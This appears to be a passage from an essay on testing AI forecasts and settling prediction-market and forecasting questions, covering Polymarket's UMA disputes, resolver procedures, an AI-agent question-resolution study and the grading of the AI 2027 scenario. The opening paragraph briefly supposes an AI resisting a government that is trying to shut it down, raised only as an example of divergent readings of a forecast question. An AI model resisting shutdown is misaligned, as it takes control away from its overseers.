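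People may also accept an outcome without changing their view, and sometimes they are right to. If Asha and Ben both thought an event was 60% likely, its occurrence favours neither of them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a sceptic expects a YES to come from a technicality while a concerned participant imagines an AI resisting a government that is trying to shut it down. Separate questions for mild and severe versions would reduce this problem. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. Someone who said they would move from 0.1% to 1% but stayed at 0.1% would then have to explain why.

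Disagreements about the distant future are the hardest to test with conditional forecasts. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, and no result from 2030 can be much evidence for or against that. Several results together might provide more evidence than one. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to consider every combination of four warning signs, due in 2030 or 2050. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four appeared and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. These multiples are rough, since only seven people answered and two of them had raised their starting estimates substantially since the main survey.

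The dispute about AGI and economic disruption is easier to test than the one about extinction, because many of the people involved expect different outcomes within ten years. If a system passes an agreed test of AGI in 2029 and growth is still 3% in 2035, someone who gave explosive growth a 90% chance within five years of AGI will have made a bad forecast, while someone who expected such growth to take until 2080 will not.

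## Settling the question when the evidence arrives

An agreed test of AGI only helps if somebody can judge whether a system passed it. Nobody has much practice at judging AGI. The people who resolve forecasting questions rule on wars, elections and company filings every week, and even simple questions cause disputes. In June 2026, Polymarket's users argued over whether a company had sold Bitcoin.

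The contract's question was "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" The company, by then renamed Strategy, sold 32 Bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1, the day after the deadline. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports a trading volume of more than $60 million, while Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports more than $85 million.

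### The resolver's procedure

Whatever the subject, a resolver can work through the same eight steps:

1. Save the full text of the question, with the date of every edit, and decide which version governs.
2. Split the criteria into separate conditions.
3. Look for evidence for and against each condition, and keep copies in case a page changes.
4. Check who produced the evidence and whether outsiders can repeat it.
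5. Date the event.
6. Publish a draft ruling with reasons.
7. Hear objections for a fixed period.
8. Rule, or annul the question.

The title and rules of the Strategy market set three conditions: Strategy had to sell Bitcoin, any amount counted, and the sale had to happen by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31. The main evidence was the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which gave its figures "as of May 31, 2026, 4:00 p.m. Eastern Time". Strategy was reporting on itself, but a company has strong legal reasons not to invent a sale in such a filing. Its executive chairman had also said beforehand that it would probably sell some Bitcoin.

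These steps point to YES if the question is only about the sale. Polymarket took it to be about public confirmation as well. According to a note on its bulletin board, "confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify".

Polymarket uses a proposed answer instead of a draft ruling. According to its documentation, the proposer posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, the two sides debate for 24 to 48 hours, and then holders of UMA's digital token vote for about 48 hours. Users disputed two proposals of NO in the Strategy market, so the token holders had to choose between NO, YES and "too early". NO traded at 99.8 cents while the vote was pending, which means traders were almost certain that the voters would follow Polymarket's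 note.

Two hours is long enough to check a football score but not to rerun a test of AGI. Anyone with a large position can delay settlement by a few days for $750, though even a fully disputed question takes only four to six days to settle.

### Letter or intent

In spring 2026, Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah wouldn't agree to a ceasefire. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, reports that Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted. The Lebanese government isn't Hezbollah, so the truce didn't fit the question's literal wording, but it might have been what the writer had in mind if the question was meant to track whether the fighting would stop. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*,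 describes a similar dispute over whether an interim deal met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

The argument for applying a question's wording literally is that everyone could read the same words before they bet. A resolver who follows the question's purpose has to guess what that purpose was, and the losers will suspect her of favoring the winners. But no question writer can foresee every case. If a question asks whether an AI will hold a full-time job, a strictly literal resolver would have to answer yes when a company adds its scheduling software to the payroll.

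A sensible compromise is to follow a question's wording when careful readers agree on what it means, and to use the question's purpose only to choose between reasonable readings. When the wording is clear but gives an absurd answer, the right response depends on what the platform is for. An exchange should probably pay out according to the wording, because traders have staked money on it. A forecasting site can annul the question, because a misleading result is worth little to its readers.

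Past rulings can also conflict with the rules, as they did in the dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the token holders had already ruled that an earlier jacket wasn't a suit because most news organisations didn't call it one. When journalists began to use the word for similar outfits, the token holders had to choose between their precedent and the media consensus they were supposed to follow. Similarly, if news outlets get used to calling the latest models AGI, a contract that accepts "a consensus of credible reporting" could move towards YES without any new system.

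### Which date counts

Suppose a laboratory has a qualifying system in November 2029 and announces it in January 2030, and an independent evaluator confirms it in April. A question with a deadline of January 1, 2030 resolves YES only if its rules go by when the capability existed rather than when it was announced or confirmed.

Most people care about the date a system first meets the question's criteria, but only the developer may know it. The announcement date is public and precise, but the developer chooses it and could move it across the question's deadline. Verification gives the firmest evidence, but it makes the answer depend on how busy the evaluator is.

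The choice of reading affects the price long before the deadline. A trader in the Strategy market who saw a 60% chance of a sale by May 31, and a 30% chance that any such sale would also be public by then, would have valued a YES share at 60 cents if the sale only had to happen by that date and at 18 cents if it also had to be public.

For most questions, the best solution is to require the event to happen by the deadline but accept evidence for some time afterwards. One extra day would have been enough to include Strategy's filing. An AGI question might need six months, and traders' money would stay tied up during that time.

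### Developers' results and unreleased models

A developer can publish results on the day it releases a model, and it probably knows better than anyone how to get good performance out of it. But it also wants a high score. OpenAI's published figures for Astra changed within days of the launch. Independent testers have less reason to favor the model, but they may take months or never test it. A resolver can treat the developer's result as provisional. For example, if outsiders reproduce it within six months, the question resolves YES as of the date the developer published it.

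Questions about unreleased models are harder to settle. AI Futures Project's August update to its forecasts dates Anthropic's Mythos Preview to April 7, 2026, but its internal deployment to February 24. The answer to a question about such a model with a March 31 deadline would have depended on whether internal use counted.

Internal models are worth counting mainly because their effects may begin inside the company, especially if they speed up AI research. The group now estimates separately how much public and internal models speed up software research. But outsiders usually can't test an internal model, and employees who know about it could bet on the question. A drafter can choose to count an unreleased model only if a named outside evaluator has tested it, though this would miss any model the company kept entirely to itself.

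### Clarifying the question afterwards

According to *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* (Frances, 2026), Polymarket added its note on the Strategy market after the conflict had begun. Several traders complained that it was changing the rules after most of the trading had taken place. Someone who had bought 1,000 YES shares at 60 cents stood to lose $600 because of a requirement she might never have seen.

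Polymarket's documentation allows clarifications in rare cases but says they "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". The note seems to break that rule if we judge by the market's title alone, because selling Bitcoin and confirming a sale are different events. Polymarket's best defence is that it tells traders to rely on a market's rules and not its title. If the rules already required confirmation by the deadline, the note only made that requirement explicit.

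Refusing to clarify anything isn't much better, because the voters would still have to pick a reading, and in the meantime more people would trade on the wrong one. The timing of a clarification matters most. If Polymarket had clarified in August 2026 whether an executive's personal opinion could settle its OpenAI contract, it would have helped both sides. Adding the same clarification after Greg Brockman's remarks on September 3 would have decided which side won.

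Clarifications do less damage on Metaculus, where forecasters can change their forecasts. But Metaculus averages scores over a question's life, so a forecaster who had read the question differently still loses points for the weeks before the clarification. Resolvers could reduce the unfairness by scoring only forecasts made after it.

### Who gets to rule

| Platform | Who rules | Main advantage | Main drawback |
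|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Staff, or a named council for some important questions | They can annul a flawed question | Hard questions take up a lot of staff time |
| Manifold | Usually the person who created the question | The creator knows what it was meant to ask | The creator may be biased, or gone by the deadline |
| Kalshi | Staff, with a committee to review outcomes | Someone identifiable is responsible | The exchange rules on its own contracts |
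| Polymarket | The proposer, or UMA's token holders after two disputes | Traders can challenge an answer | Voters may have bet on the result |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Kalshi usually has a staff member with good judgement decide whether the criteria are met. Formally, the exchange's rulebook (Kalshi, 2024) gives that decision to the Outcome Review Committee, a committee of its board. The board can normally overrule its committees, but not this one. At least 35% of the directors must have no material relationship with the exchange, which excludes anyone who traded there as a member in the past year. These rules give some protection against interference, though the committee is still part of a company that wants to keep its customers.

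Polymarket's system has attracted the most criticism. UMA token holders get votes in proportion to their tokens, and most are anonymous. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters were linked to Polymarket accounts, and in nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

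In March 2025 one large holder used about 25% of the voting power in the vote to settle a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal. The market resolved YES, although the two countries hadn't reached an agreement. If a simple majority decides, a voter with 25% needs only a third of the remaining votes to win. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused refunds.

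James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. UMA penalises people who vote with the minority, and Astral Codex Ten argues that honest voters can profit by outvoting an attacker. Token holders also have a reason to be honest because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the system. Astral Codex Ten considers the mineral-deal market the system's only real failure.

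The Journal's figures show a conflict of interest, but not how often it changed a result. A voter with a stake in the outcome may have held few tokens, or may have voted for the right answer anyway. The penalty works well when the truth is obvious, because each voter expects the others to choose it. On a less clear question, such as whether OpenAI has announced AGI, the safest vote may be whatever the largest holders or Polymarket seem to favor.

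UMA has tried to prevent disputes by restricting who can propose answers. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, Risk Labs manages, at its own discretion, a list of addresses with a record of accurate proposals. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month of enforcement, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. But by early June 2026, Polymarket had had over 1,150 disputed markets that year, more than in all of 2025. Growth in trading could explain much of the increase. The list also doesn't affect who votes on disputes. Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025) proposed giving Polymarket more control over the process but left disputes to the token holders.

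### How often rulings go wrong

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate for a system in which AI agents write and settle the questions. The disputes that reach the news don't reveal such a rate.

The agents started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent read a text, searched the web and proposed between one and seven rough questions, and another added precise criteria. Other agents then rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could settle it, and the system kept only those with the top mark on all three. After it also removed duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts remained. All were due to be settled between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

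In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The agents were instructed to be "extremely literal", to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost a lot of money on the question, to list every search they had made, and to point out where the argument might be wrong. The same instructions would be useful for human resolvers.

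An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each. The agents had made four mistakes: one wrong YES, one wrong NO, and two questions that they should have annulled. Three of the 100 questions needed annulment because the data weren't available, in one case due to a US government shutdown.

Bosse and colleagues turn these counts into estimates by assuming that every error rate was equally likely beforehand. This amounts to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the sample:

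Annulment rate = (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9%

Settlement error rate = (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 4.9%

The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments and 1.6% to 9.8% for errors. The paper compares the 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% for Metaculus' human-written questions.

This is weak evidence that the agents write better questions than people do. The interval for annulments includes 8%, and outside forecasters rated 12 of the 149 questions they reviewed, also about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The agents also discarded nine-tenths of their drafts and asked only about the next three months, while some Metaculus questions run for decades.

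An error rate of 4.9% is respectable, since an agent that answered NO to every question would have been wrong on about 30% of them. But the agents were bad at recognising when a question had no valid answer. They annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, and without the tiebreaker they would have annulled none.

They also struggled to show that something obscure hadn't happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that the Treasury hadn't added them.

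A question about AGI would probably be much harder for them. Most of the news questions concern an official act or a published figure, such as how many named storms the National Hurricane Center lists for the season. No official body publishes a list of AGIs, and the agent that checks whether a question can be settled would probably reject most questions about AGI. Over ten years, tests also go out of date and sources disappear. The researchers sorted the questions into twelve topics, none of which was AI, so the 4.9% is weak evidence of how often an AGI question would be settled wrongly.

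### When AI helps to judge AI

Gemini 3 Pro settled most of these questions and was also the most accurate forecaster the study scored on them. If it tends to miss obscure events, it could forecast NO, fail to find the event when settling the question, and get credit for a wrong answer.

The ranking is probably still correct. Gemini's Brier score was 0.134 and GPT-5's was 0.149, a gap of 0.015. If 2% of the answers were reversed, correcting them would close the gap only if GPT-5's forecasts on those questions averaged about 38 percentage points closer to the right answer than Gemini's.

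The conflict of interest is more serious if an AI system helps decide whether AI is general. The judging model's developer may profit from the ruling, and a rival company's model isn't clearly neutral, since the whole industry could gain from a declaration that AGI has arrived. The judging model may also share the weakness being tested. For example, a model that can't tell sound legal advice from plausible nonsense will accept such nonsense from another model.

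Adding AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because similar judges can all agree on the same wrong answer. In the study, two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed on 100 or more with a third agent that had different instructions.

Bosse and colleagues' results suggest that, for AGI questions, AI agents could reasonably collect the evidence and look for objections, while people named in the criteria read the sources and make the ruling. The ruling should list the models the resolvers used, so that forecasters can see any conflict of interest.

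### Grading "AI 2027" without a fixed rule

Forecasters who don't write criteria in advance end up judging their own predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives a small example. Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After a wave of AI-generated proofs, he decided the prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the outcome more ambiguous than he had assumed.

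The AI Futures Project had more work to do in grading *AI 2027*, a scenario that mixes numerical predictions with a story. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The 65% depends on how the group combined 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group first combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the seven computing predictions averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged about 53%.

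The group preferred categories because it considers computing power less important than what AI can do with it. That's a fair reason, and the choice is hard to call self-serving because it made the scenario look less accurate. But another grader could have reported 84% from the same data.

The choice of baseline also matters. The group's original graph of how long a coding task AI could handle contained an error. Progress was 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace on a corrected central path.

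The forecast of AI's effect on the speed of software research got a grade of only 17%. One of the graders explained in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the speed-up's level, not of how fast it was rising. Suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5 times, and later evidence suggested that it had risen from 1.1 to 1.3. Progress would be zero if measured from the original starting point of 1.3, but exactly on schedule if measured from the revised one of 1.1.

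When the group graded the scenario again in August 2026, it got 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method, and Daniel Kokotajlo used about 75% for his forecast. Events may have caught up with the scenario a little, but the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't measure an acceleration, because the group had also changed the list of predictions. It had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of its worst misses, a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best actual score was 74.5%. It had also removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

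The largest miss in August was on public attention to AI. A survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the group than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may well be right about the survey, but a resolver bound by written criteria would have had to use it or annul the question.

The group published its estimates in a spreadsheet, so readers can try other choices. Those choices affect the forecast. Kokotajlo calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%.
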